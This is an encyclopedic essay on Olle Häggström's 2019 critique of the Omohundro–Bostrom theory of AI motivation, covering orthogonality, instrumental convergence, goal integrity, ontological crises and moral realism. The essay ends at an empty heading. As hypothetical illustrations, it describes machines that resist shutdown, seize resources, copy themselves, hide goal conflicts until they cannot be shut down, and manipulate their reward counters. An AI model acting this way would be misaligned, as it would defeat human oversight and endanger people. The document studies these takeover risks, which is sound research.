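# Olle Häggström's 2019 challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom theory of AI motivation

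## The theory of AI goals that Häggström examined, 2008 to 2018

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), by Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, is about the goals a superintelligent machine would have, meaning one that vastly outperforms humans across the full range of cognitive skills. The main theory of such goals goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Häggström looked for weak points in the theory by considering goals that refer to themselves, a challenge that Max Tegmark drew from physics, the possibility of objective moral truths, and the messiness of human motivation. He judged his criticisms "far from conclusive", but reason enough for caution about the theory's predictions and for further work on its scope and foundations. *Foresight*, a journal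 of future studies, published the paper online on 25 October 2018 and in its issue of 11 March 2019 (pages 153–166), and Häggström cites it as a 2019 work.

In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Häggström observed in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020) that if this happens, everything depends on what the machines are motivated to do. By his account, academics ignored the matter almost entirely for half a century after Turing's remarks.

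### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

The theory starts from a distinction between final and instrumental goals, which Häggström set out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to two later critics. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to its final goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would seek steel only because steel can become paperclips, and would stop seeking it if it found a way to make more paperclips from aluminium.

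Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named and stated the first of the theory's two parts, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He pictured a graph with intelligence and final goals on perpendicular axes (hence "orthogonal"), where every point stands for a possible agent. Häggström finds an earlier, less explicit version of the idea in a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

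The hedge "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory that complicated goals require, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom regarded these as minor qualifications. He also confined the claim to logical possibility, so it implies that a superintelligence could have a humane final goal but doesn't explain how to give it one.

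How plausible the thesis is depends a lot on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He deliberately avoided the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, this man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on a Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis concerns only that kind of intelligence.

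The brief positive argument for the thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. An opponent might answer that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs with it, and that these beliefs would by themselves motivate the agent. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate action without some desire. Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view. He pointed out that it would also hold if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from such beliefs, or if high intelligence did not bring those beliefs in the first place. These possibilities fall well short of a proof, and Bostrom himself wrote only of "briefly arguing" for the thesis.

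### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom saw three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, even if it could have almost any final goal. One could ask what its designers intended, assuming they were competent; what it inherited from a human brain, if it was built as a copy of one; or which means would serve nearly any end. The third approach leads to the instrumental convergence thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will adopt many of the same instrumental goals, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

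The underlying idea comes from Omohundro (2008). *The Basic AI Drives* describes "drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro presented the argument in a ten-minute conference talk in Memphis that March, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is still a good introduction to it. His example is a robot whose builders want it only to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so a sufficiently powerful one will resist being switched off. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself, and to acquire resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

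Much of the talk concerns self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient performs better for the whole of its future, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a rewrite that accidentally altered its goals would do lasting damage, as judged by its current goals, so Omohundro expected such a system to clarify its goals before changing anything. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Under a theorem from the foundations of microeconomics, as Omohundro summarized it, an agent must act as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function or else be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would look for every such weakness in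 itself and remove it unless doing so took too many resources.

Bostrom called Omohundro's papers "pioneering" and kept the core of them. He added the other half of the theory by stating the orthogonality thesis explicitly. He also dropped the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. He also gave more attention to cases where an agent would have no reason to pursue the convergent goals. He listed five of these goals: self-preservation, goal integrity (keeping one's final goal unchanged), cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Häggström's slightly shorter list replaces cognitive enhancement and better technology with self-improvement.

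Any agent whose final goal concerns the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can do more for that goal if it still exists. For software that can copy itself at will, the survival of one particular copy may hardly matter, as long as something continues to work towards the goal. Cognitive enhancement normally helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions, but thinking also uses resources. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Extra resources can be useful even for a goal that seems limited. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could find a use for unlimited resources, since after making them it could keep checking that it had counted correctly. Each check would be worth less than the last, but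 the machine would continue if it had nothing better to do.

Omohundro expected advanced systems to approach the ideal agent of economic theory, but Bostrom saw no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs about probabilities. An agent that never bets, or never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and saves some effort. Bostrom was writing about beliefs, and a similar doubt about preferences would be more serious for the theory, because an agent with circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) has no utility function to protect.

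### Why a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal

Goal integrity is the entry on the list that matters most for Häggström's paper. He illustrates the argument for it with a paperclip maximizer that is considering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than producing paperclips. To decide, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another. Its goal is still to maximize paperclips, since it has not yet changed it, so it judges the two options by which would lead to more paperclips.

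The machine estimates how many paperclips will result if it keeps its goal and how many if it switches to protecting ecosystems. As a superintelligence, it would spend the future making paperclips in the first case and tending forests and coral reefs in the second. The first estimate is therefore normally far higher, and the machine declines to switch. It may understand the case for ecosystems better than any ecologist, but that case has no bearing on the number of paperclips. Omohundro made the same point with an agent that loves books and is advised by an arsonist to want to burn them. The change would make the agent work against everything it now cares about, so it has every reason to refuse.

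The argument applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will revise its instrumental goals as it learns new things. It also describes what usually happens, and Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for exceptions, such as when other agents can read the machine's goals.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow outlook, see that ecosystems are worth more by some more fundamental measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it came across a worthier aim, and then pursuing that. This answer is correct, but it makes goal integrity close to true by definition for any agent with a fixed final goal, and it does not settle whether the machines people build will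 have one.

### From the two theses to catastrophe

Neither thesis is alarming by itself. If only the orthogonality thesis held, a superintelligence might care about nothing except the decimals of pi, but it might also calculate them without gathering resources or guarding itself. If only the instrumental convergence thesis held, it would do both, but perhaps to serve goals that every sufficiently intelligent being comes to share, and those goals might be benevolent.

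Together, the two theses are much less reassuring. Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. In many situations, the first machine would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. He noted that humans might be threats and are certainly made of matter the machine could use. Good behaviour early on would be weak evidence of safety, because the machine might cooperate only until it expected to calculate more decimals without humanity. In a June 2015 blog post, Häggström discussed the version of this worry in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine whose goals conflict with human values has an instrumental reason to hide the conflict until people can no longer shut it down.

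Bostrom claimed to predict which instrumental goals a superintelligence would pursue, but not its particular actions, which might be too clever for anyone to anticipate. Häggström saw a different limit, holding that the theory yields predictions only about what might plausibly happen under various circumstances.

### Häggström's route to the paper

The early entries in Häggström's *List of publications* are nearly all in probability theory, on subjects such as percolation and random walks. In December 2012 he attended a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, where he and three co-authors had a paper on neural networks, and heard Omohundro speak about the drives. By June 2014 he was defending Omohundro's argument in Swedish on his blog. The blogger Per Kraulis had objected that the urges to survive, multiply and take over are products of biological evolution, so a machine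 without that history would lack them. Häggström replied that some developers use evolutionary methods to build AI, and that somebody might install such urges on purpose. He thought by far the most important reply was Omohundro's argument that a machine with a harmless final goal would arrive at much the same behaviour just by working out what the goal requires.

However, Häggström never fully accepted the theory. In a footnote to *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), a September post on Bostrom's book, he considered the possibility that any sufficiently advanced superintelligence would discover an objective morality and act on it. He guessed that this was probably false but did not think he could rule it out, and he saw that it would contradict both the orthogonality thesis and goal integrity. He found both plausible, but wrote that they had "by no means been deductively demonstrated"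 and that either might be wrong. In another footnote he referred readers to Tegmark's critique. The day before, in *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), he had asked whether human values might be incoherent beyond repair. Three of the four criticisms in the later paper thus have forerunners in these two posts. In June 2015 Häggström repeated that he was "not 100% convinced" of the theory, but called it "the best and pretty much only game in town" for predicting how a superintelligent AI would behave.

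Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) has a section on the goals of a superintelligent machine, in which he relied on arguments from Tegmark's critical paper as well as Omohundro's. That year he also began to call the two theses together the Omohundro–Bostrom theory. The name is also among the keywords of his survey of superintelligence, *Thinking in advance about the last algorithm we ever need to invent* (Häggström, 2018).

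On 1 October 2018 Häggström announced that *Foresight* had accepted the new paper, and quoted from its introduction. In it he set aside when and how suddenly superintelligence might arrive, to concentrate on what goals such a machine would have. He wrote that the two theses lack the precision of mathematical theorems and have "elements of vagueness and tentativeness". He wanted to discuss some reasons to doubt them, mostly to stress that their validity and range still needed work, and did not intend to show "that they are wrong or useless". Häggström is a probabilist, and his approach seems to reflect a mathematician's view that a conjecture on which so much depends should have a proof, or at least a clear statement of the conditions under which it holds.

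The paper appeared in a special issue on existential risk, meaning risks that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Häggström guest-edited the issue with Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, though according to their *Guest editorial* (2019) all ten papers, including his, went through peer review. The issue grew out of a research programme in Gothenburg, where Häggström and Anders Sandberg had organized two months of daily seminars in September and October 2017. Häggström and Rhodes write in the editorial that the issue is devoted to research that participants carried out or discussed in detail at the programme, and Häggström gave the same account in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published* (2019). In another of the ten papers, Karim Jebari, whom Häggström thanks for advice on his own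 paper, and Joakim Lundborg took up the question Häggström had left aside, arguing that a very rapid machine takeover is less likely than many had supposed.

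## Three doubts about whether an agent has a stable final goal

The Omohundro–Bostrom theory assumes that an agent has a final goal and keeps it as it becomes more intelligent. Three of the four challenges in Häggström's paper cast doubt on that assumption. They concern goals that refer to the agent itself, goals that lose their meaning when the agent learns better physics, and what Häggström calls in the abstract "the messy case of human motivations".

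### Goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence

Bostrom himself gave an exception, the intelligent mind that wants to be stupid. Häggström's paper develops it and adds others, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström note in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020).

Suppose a superintelligent machine's final goal is to be stupid. Because it is very good at achieving goals, it will quickly make itself stupid if it can alter its own program. If it could do this but stayed superintelligent, it would be failing at its only goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is skill at achieving goals. The combination can't last, so the orthogonality thesis is false if it is meant to cover every pairing of intelligence and goal. However, a machine with no access to its own program could remain intelligent indefinitely without achieving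 its goal, and the later distinction between strong and weak orthogonality allows for this.

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defends the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but admits near the start that the thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. The second agent's goal doesn't mention its abilities directly, but it can reach that goal only by giving some of them up.

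His most technical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of proof capable of ordinary arithmetic has a true statement that the system cannot prove. If we think of the agent as such a system, it becomes a stronger system each time it becomes more intelligent, but its goal then shifts to the Gödel statement of the still stronger system it might become next.

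The impossibility of a goal does not by itself prevent an intelligent agent from having it. Armstrong points out that such an agent could aim to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realize that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. The complexity condition rules out goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that the agent would need twenty years to check. He claims only that such agents can exist, not that an agent could move freely from one combination of intelligence and final goal to another. On that reading, even the machine that wants to be stupid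 is possible for the moment before it acts, but Armstrong excludes it, partly because it is hard to see how an agent with that goal could have become intelligent. For machines that people could build, he argues only that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little, and he thinks this weaker claim has nearly all the same practical implications.

Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" arguably covers these cases already. Miller and colleagues take it to mean that the thesis is a guide to what is typically possible, not an infallible principle, in which case a few odd goals can't refute it. This reading is good enough for the argument about catastrophe, which needs superintelligence to be compatible with some goals that are bad for people. A paperclip maximizer's goal, for example, has nothing to do with its own intelligence. But an open-ended hedge could excuse any counterexample.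 Armstrong's version is better because it states the exceptions in advance.

His exclusion covers some goals that people might choose. A cautious designer might want a machine to stay at its present level of ability, and that goal refers to the machine's intelligence just as the goal of being stupid does. Self-reference can also defeat goal integrity. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that acts from values such as compassion. This agent would change its goals because its present goal requires it to.

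### Tegmark's physics challenge

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, questioned goal integrity, which he calls goal retention. He grants that it sounds plausible, since few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. But an agent also has a reason to improve its understanding of the world, and Tegmark saw a tension between the two. His argument comes to this:

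1. An agent that becomes more intelligent will form a more accurate picture of the world.
2. Its designers can state its final goal only in terms of the picture they have now.
3. The more accurate picture may contain nothing that those terms describe.
4. In that case the goal no longer ranks outcomes, and the agent can neither pursue it nor protect it.

If this is right, some agents cannot keep their goals, even if they want to. That contradicts goal integrity, which is part of the instrumental convergence thesis. It also counts against the orthogonality thesis, because an agent can't easily hold a goal that rests on a mistake if it is intelligent enough to see the mistake.

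Tegmark's example is an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. A paperclip maximizer considering a new goal can compare how many paperclips there would be if it kept its current goal or switched. This AI would have to compare the number of souls in heaven, but both numbers are zero, or, if "soul" has turned out to be meaningless, there are no numbers to compare. The argument for goal integrity therefore fails, because the AI has no reason to keep its goal or to give it up.

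One way out, which Tegmark does not discuss, is that a careful reasoner would seldom be completely certain. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that souls exist. If they don't, all its actions are equally good, so it chooses what would be best if they do, and goes on promoting church attendance. This works when the thing the agent cares about doesn't exist, but not when the agent concludes that its goal was never clear enough to apply to anything, which Tegmark thinks might happen to a goal like maximizing the meaningfulness of human life.

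Designers could also plan for the discovery. Miller and colleagues describe an AI whose goal is to do one thing if a conjecture about prime numbers is true and another if it is false. When the AI settles the conjecture, it does not need to change its goal, which covered both cases from the start. Similarly, the designers of the soul-saving machine could include instructions for a world without souls. But they would have to think of that possibility first, and a revolution in physics may reveal one that nobody has considered.

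A more general reply is that the agent could translate its goal into the new terms. Bostrom allowed for this in a footnote citing Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which had raised the problem three years before Tegmark. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, including the model's states and objects. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal is not well defined in the new one. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

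De Blanc proposed to leave the old utility function alone and build a map from the new ontology back to the old one. For each state *s* of the new model, the map gives a probability φ(*t* | *s*) that it corresponds to the old state *t*. The utility of *s* is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(*s*) = Σ_t φ(*t* | *s*) × U_old(*t*)

He chose the map by looking for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These predictions include the results of the agent's actions and what the agent will observe.

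He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a computer search was, after rounding:

| Position in the new model | Corresponding position in the old model |
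|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Both the old utility function and the translated one give 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But suppose its goal had been to stand in old position 2. The same map would then give new position 2 a utility of 1 and new position 3 a utility of about 0.5. The agent would still have a definite goal, but it would now partly value a position that its old goal did not cover, and another reasonable method might have treated that position differently.

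De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Translating a goal into a new theory should be easiest when the new theory explains why the old one worked. Temperature is an example, since quantum physics has its own account of it and thermometers still give the same readings. The concept of a paperclip would presumably survive a change of physics too, but the concept of souls in heaven would not, because nothing in the new theory would play the same role. Tegmark's challenge is therefore serious for goals that rest on vague or mistaken ideas, and much weaker for goals about ordinary physical objects.

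Even where translation is possible, something has to determine which translation is right. The agent can't pick the one that leads to more of what it wants, because until it has chosen, it doesn't know what it wants in the new terms. De Blanc imagined that programmers would supply a translation procedure before they turned the agent on. They could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever physics the agent believes in, but he objected that such an agent might manipulate the signal instead of changing the world. Armstrong takes this route in arguing that an ideally intelligent agent could have any goal. He pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal and explicitly leaves aside the difficulties of measurement.

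Tegmark also argued that an AI that came to understand itself might subvert its goal. He compared this to people using contraceptives and drinking diet soda, even though evolution optimized them to pass on their genes. He explained that people feel loyal only to a hodgepodge of emotional preferences, which used to serve reproduction fairly well. This explanation weakens his analogy, because if people never had the spread of their genes as a final goal, they are not abandoning a final goal when they use contraceptives.

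Miller and colleagues give a similar reply about wireheading, in which an AI manipulates the internal counter that measures its success instead of doing its task. They conclude that the AI's final goal was always a high number on the counter and that people had been mistaken about it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) took seriously the related worry that intelligent systems might swap their goals for easier ones, and they formalized Omohundro's argument to find where it fails. Tegmark's example of his genes is better understood as a failure to install the intended goal. Such a failure would be a grave problem for designers even if goal integrity held without exception.

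The physics challenge does not make superintelligence look safer. Tegmark thought that the only goals guaranteed to stay well defined were purely physical ones, such as maximizing the computational capacity of the universe, and he saw no reason to believe that any of them would ensure humanity's survival. His standard was high, since he held that a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. An agent could manage with a much less precise goal, because it can count paperclips without any view about where each particle should go.

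### Human motivation

Tegmark also appealed to experience. People become much more intelligent as they grow up but do not always keep their childhood goals, and he saw hints that readiness to change goals increases with intelligence. Humans were the only clear example of general intelligence when Häggström wrote his paper, so it matters whether the theory fits them.

Most people could not name a final goal that all their other goals serve. A means can also become an end. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to enjoy it and keep running long after losing the weight, without ever deciding to treat it as an end in itself. Bostrom discussed a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake. He suggested that this person might have a deeper goal, such as being someone who cares about another person. The weakness of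 this explanation is that one can nearly always find such a goal, whatever a person does, so it doesn't predict how anyone will behave.

In a 2019 interview with the philosopher John Danaher, Häggström discussed problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals separately from incoherent goals, according to the show notes on Philosophical Disquisitions (2019). The distinction matters because both theses and goal integrity depend on it. If an agent has no final goal, nobody can use these ideas to predict what it will do, even though they are not exactly false of it.

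*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a biological reason to think living things are like this. An organism judges good and bad through many mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. The paper concludes that no single utility function could replace them. It also infers that AI, which lacks an organism's drive to maintain itself, does not value survival or growth at the expense of others. This second conclusion does not follow from the biology alone, because Omohundro derived self-preservation from almost any goal, without assuming an evolved drive.

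Häggström gave his own answer in 2021, arguing that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than a sign that humans are more intelligent than a single-minded machine would be. He thought people's obsession with the meaning of life suggests that they can't see clearly what their final goals are, "if we even have final goals, which is open to debate". In his account, people try one aim after another until something suits them, and social and cultural pressures easily sway them. He thought one of the closest human approximations to a paperclip maximizer's dedication was a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. For more on this confusion about goals, he referred readers to his 2019 paper and to literary fiction.

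This is a good answer to Tegmark's hint that more intelligent beings will change their goals more readily. Bostrom had made the compatible point that people may let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, so some apparent changes of goal are really discoveries. But this leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would also be unsure of its goals.

Omohundro thought a self-improving machine might begin with motives as untidy as a person's but would soon put them in order. In his Memphis talk, he considered a machine that has to play both chess and checkers. Whenever it is about to act, it must decide how much each game matters, and a utility function would settle the question.

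Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh give several reasons for doubt in *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong. No real agent can calculate the expected utility of every action, so it could obtain only part of the benefit of becoming fully rational. An agent with inconsistent preferences may be exploitable in theory but, like most people, lose little in practice. A group of agents might also agree to forgo full rationality to stay cohesive. Finally, an agent that maximizes a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out, so an agent that doesn't fully understand itself could permanently lose some of its values by adopting one. This last reason is especially awkward for the theory because it closely resembles the argument for goal integrity. An agent that doesn't fully understand its values has much the same reason to reject a utility function that may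 omit some of them as a paperclip maximizer has to reject a new goal of preserving forests.

The same post uses humans as possible counterexamples to Omohundro's drives. If an AI could have any motivation that a human has, the drives ought to appear in people generally. Yet many people reject high-powered careers, and few often try to become more rational. Some oppose it, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. The theory therefore requires either that superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a significant part of humanity, or that ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and his co-authors found this potentially plausible but saw no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper. They thought that AI systems of a generic design almost certainly *could* develop the drives, but that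 the claim that they very likely *would* needed further assumptions.

Readers of the post replied that human lives are short and learning takes up a lot of them, so a person may have sensible reasons not to pursue self-improvement, and most of these would not apply to a machine. They also replied that someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as people do when they spend money on a trip to Tahiti. These replies deal with many of the examples, but they depend on people having ends distinct from their means, which is the claim in doubt.

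In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong used human variety to support the orthogonality thesis. Humanity includes religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and he argued that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could give it any goal that some human has had. This argument is compatible with using the range of human behaviour as evidence against a strong form of instrumental convergence. Armstrong also noted that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of a machine whose programmers give it a separate utility function, because they could replace that function with any other. Many designs, including neural networks, have no such separate part, and it is much less obvious that these machines have a final goal to protect.

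## Moral realism and the dispute with Müller and Cannon

The remaining challenge in Häggström's 2019 paper concerns moral truth. If some things are objectively right or wrong, much as some statements of arithmetic are objectively true, a superintelligent machine might discover that filling the world with paperclips is wrong and change its final goal. Armstrong had left moral realism out of his defence of the orthogonality thesis because it was so contentious. Häggström counted it among the theory's possible weak points.

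### Three claims that must all be true

The existence of moral truths would not by itself change what the machine does. When Häggström restated the argument in 2021, he stressed that it needs two further claims. If any of the three is false, a paperclip maximizer can go on making paperclips, though for a different reason in each case:

| Claim | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Moral realism: there are objective moral truths | The machine has nothing to discover |
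| Moral cognitivism: a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths | The truths exist, but the machine may never find them |
| Moral internalism: a sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them | The machine knows that its goal is wrong and pursues it anyway |

Häggström called all three together the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, every sufficiently intelligent machine will act morally whatever goal its designers gave it, so the orthogonality thesis and goal integrity are both wrong. He was sceptical, and remarked on how benign such a universe would be. Its laws would allow matter to become intelligent and also guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent matter worked for the good.

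The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) came close to this challenge in a Swedish review of *Here Be Dragons*, published in *Filosofisk tidskrift*. He criticized Häggström's reason for rejecting objective moral truths, which was that no empirical evidence requires them. Häggström also accepted Hume's law, which separates moral claims from empirical facts, so Bergström thought he should never have expected such evidence. He asked whether Häggström, as a mathematician, had any empirical evidence for objective mathematical truths. Elsewhere in the review, he suggested that intelligence includes creativity, which might include the ability to find new final goals.

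Bergström did not connect these two points or suggest that a machine might find a new final goal by discovering moral truth. He thought that a robot only follows its program. Häggström had in any case described the possibility in a September 2014 blog post, noting that people new to thinking about superintelligence often suggest something like it.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, raised a related doubt without relying openly on moral realism. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the standard argument for existential risk from two premises:

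1. There is a realistic chance of superintelligent AI, which people could not control.
2. An agent can have any goals, however intelligent it is.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. Müller and Cannon thought that both premises were true if suitably interpreted, but that "intelligence" had a different sense in each. The premise about losing control requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a much higher level. The orthogonality premise requires only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

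Müller and Cannon tried using a single sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, they argue, orthogonality becomes hard to believe, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor use of a life, and a machine far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same.

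If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. A chess program can play superhumanly well without any information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of things outside the game, for instance its need for a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon regarded this ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. They compared a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose one battle to win the war. They asked why a machine that can widen its view far enough to threaten humanity would stop before it questioned its own goal.

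Müller and Cannon illustrated this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They listed fourteen thoughts and sorted them by whether the machine could think them under the standard argument. According to that argument, it can think that it will win if it robs a bank and bribes its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it cannot think that killing all humans has negative utility, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon saw no principled reason for drawing the line there.

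Müller and Cannon considered repairing the argument by adding one of two assumptions. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to discover. The second is that a machine might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. They thought that either assumption would need a substantial defence, which people who warned of the risk had not provided. They still thought that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and allowed that they might have missed a sound version of the argument.

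### Häggström's reply

Häggström had commented on a draft of Müller and Cannon's paper, and Müller gave him advice on his reply, which is dated 14 September 2021. Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, so "intelligence" can mean the same thing in each. He spends much of the reply working through four explanations that Müller and Cannon had suggested, and rejected, for why a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal.

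Häggström rules out a superintelligence that cannot reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence by definition has every such ability that people have. He also rules out one that revises its goals but fails to act on the new ones, since by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve. He is less sure about one that can reflect on its goals but never does. A superintelligence would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, but how often it would examine its final goal might depend on its design.

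The remaining possibility, on which Häggström mainly relies, is that the machine reflects on its final goal and keeps it. He bases this on the argument for goal integrity, which holds that a paperclip maximizer would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it led to. He allows exceptions in special situations involving other agents, such as threats.

Häggström answers the Go example by separating two meanings of "accessible". A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also come to accept it. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them. But a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, since intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. If the Go machine never accepts that killing all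 humans has negative utility, this may be because the statement is false in the machine's sense of "utility". For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins, so killing everyone has zero utility if it leaves the number of wins unchanged.

Häggström's reply does not depend on an ambiguity in the word "utility", because it also covers Jeremy Bentham's sense of pleasure and the absence of pain. Müller and Cannon explained that they had meant this sense in one of the fourteen thoughts, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion that Cannon opened on LessWrong when the paper came out. On Häggström's account, the machine could easily work out that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, or would break the Ten Commandments, but it would ask why that mattered, since it cares about neither.

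The line that Müller and Cannon found arbitrary therefore has a clear basis, because understanding a consideration is different from being moved by it. As a participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote, agents can consider any proposition, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them". Müller and Cannon maintained there that a machine with purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that one general enough to be an existential risk would be too general for orthogonality to hold. They admitted that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether some goal has to stay fixed for an agent to judge anything at all. They would need such a theory to show that a machine with wide understanding must also abandon its goal.

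Häggström goes further and claims that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that doesn't serve some goal. Müller and Cannon's own examples fit this fairly well. In one, an adult lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, which is a wider goal than winning. But the claim doesn't show that every agent has one ultimate goal it could never revise, and Häggström's argument about the paperclip maximizer needs such an agent.

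Häggström answered Lindenfors that a machine able to drop its goal for a worthier one was never a paperclip maximizer, but he conceded that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of the theory he was defending and would be false if the Tall Order were true. His reply therefore rebuts the charge that the standard argument depends on an ambiguous word, but it leaves open whether moral knowledge could change a superintelligent machine's goal.

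### One end point for goals, or many

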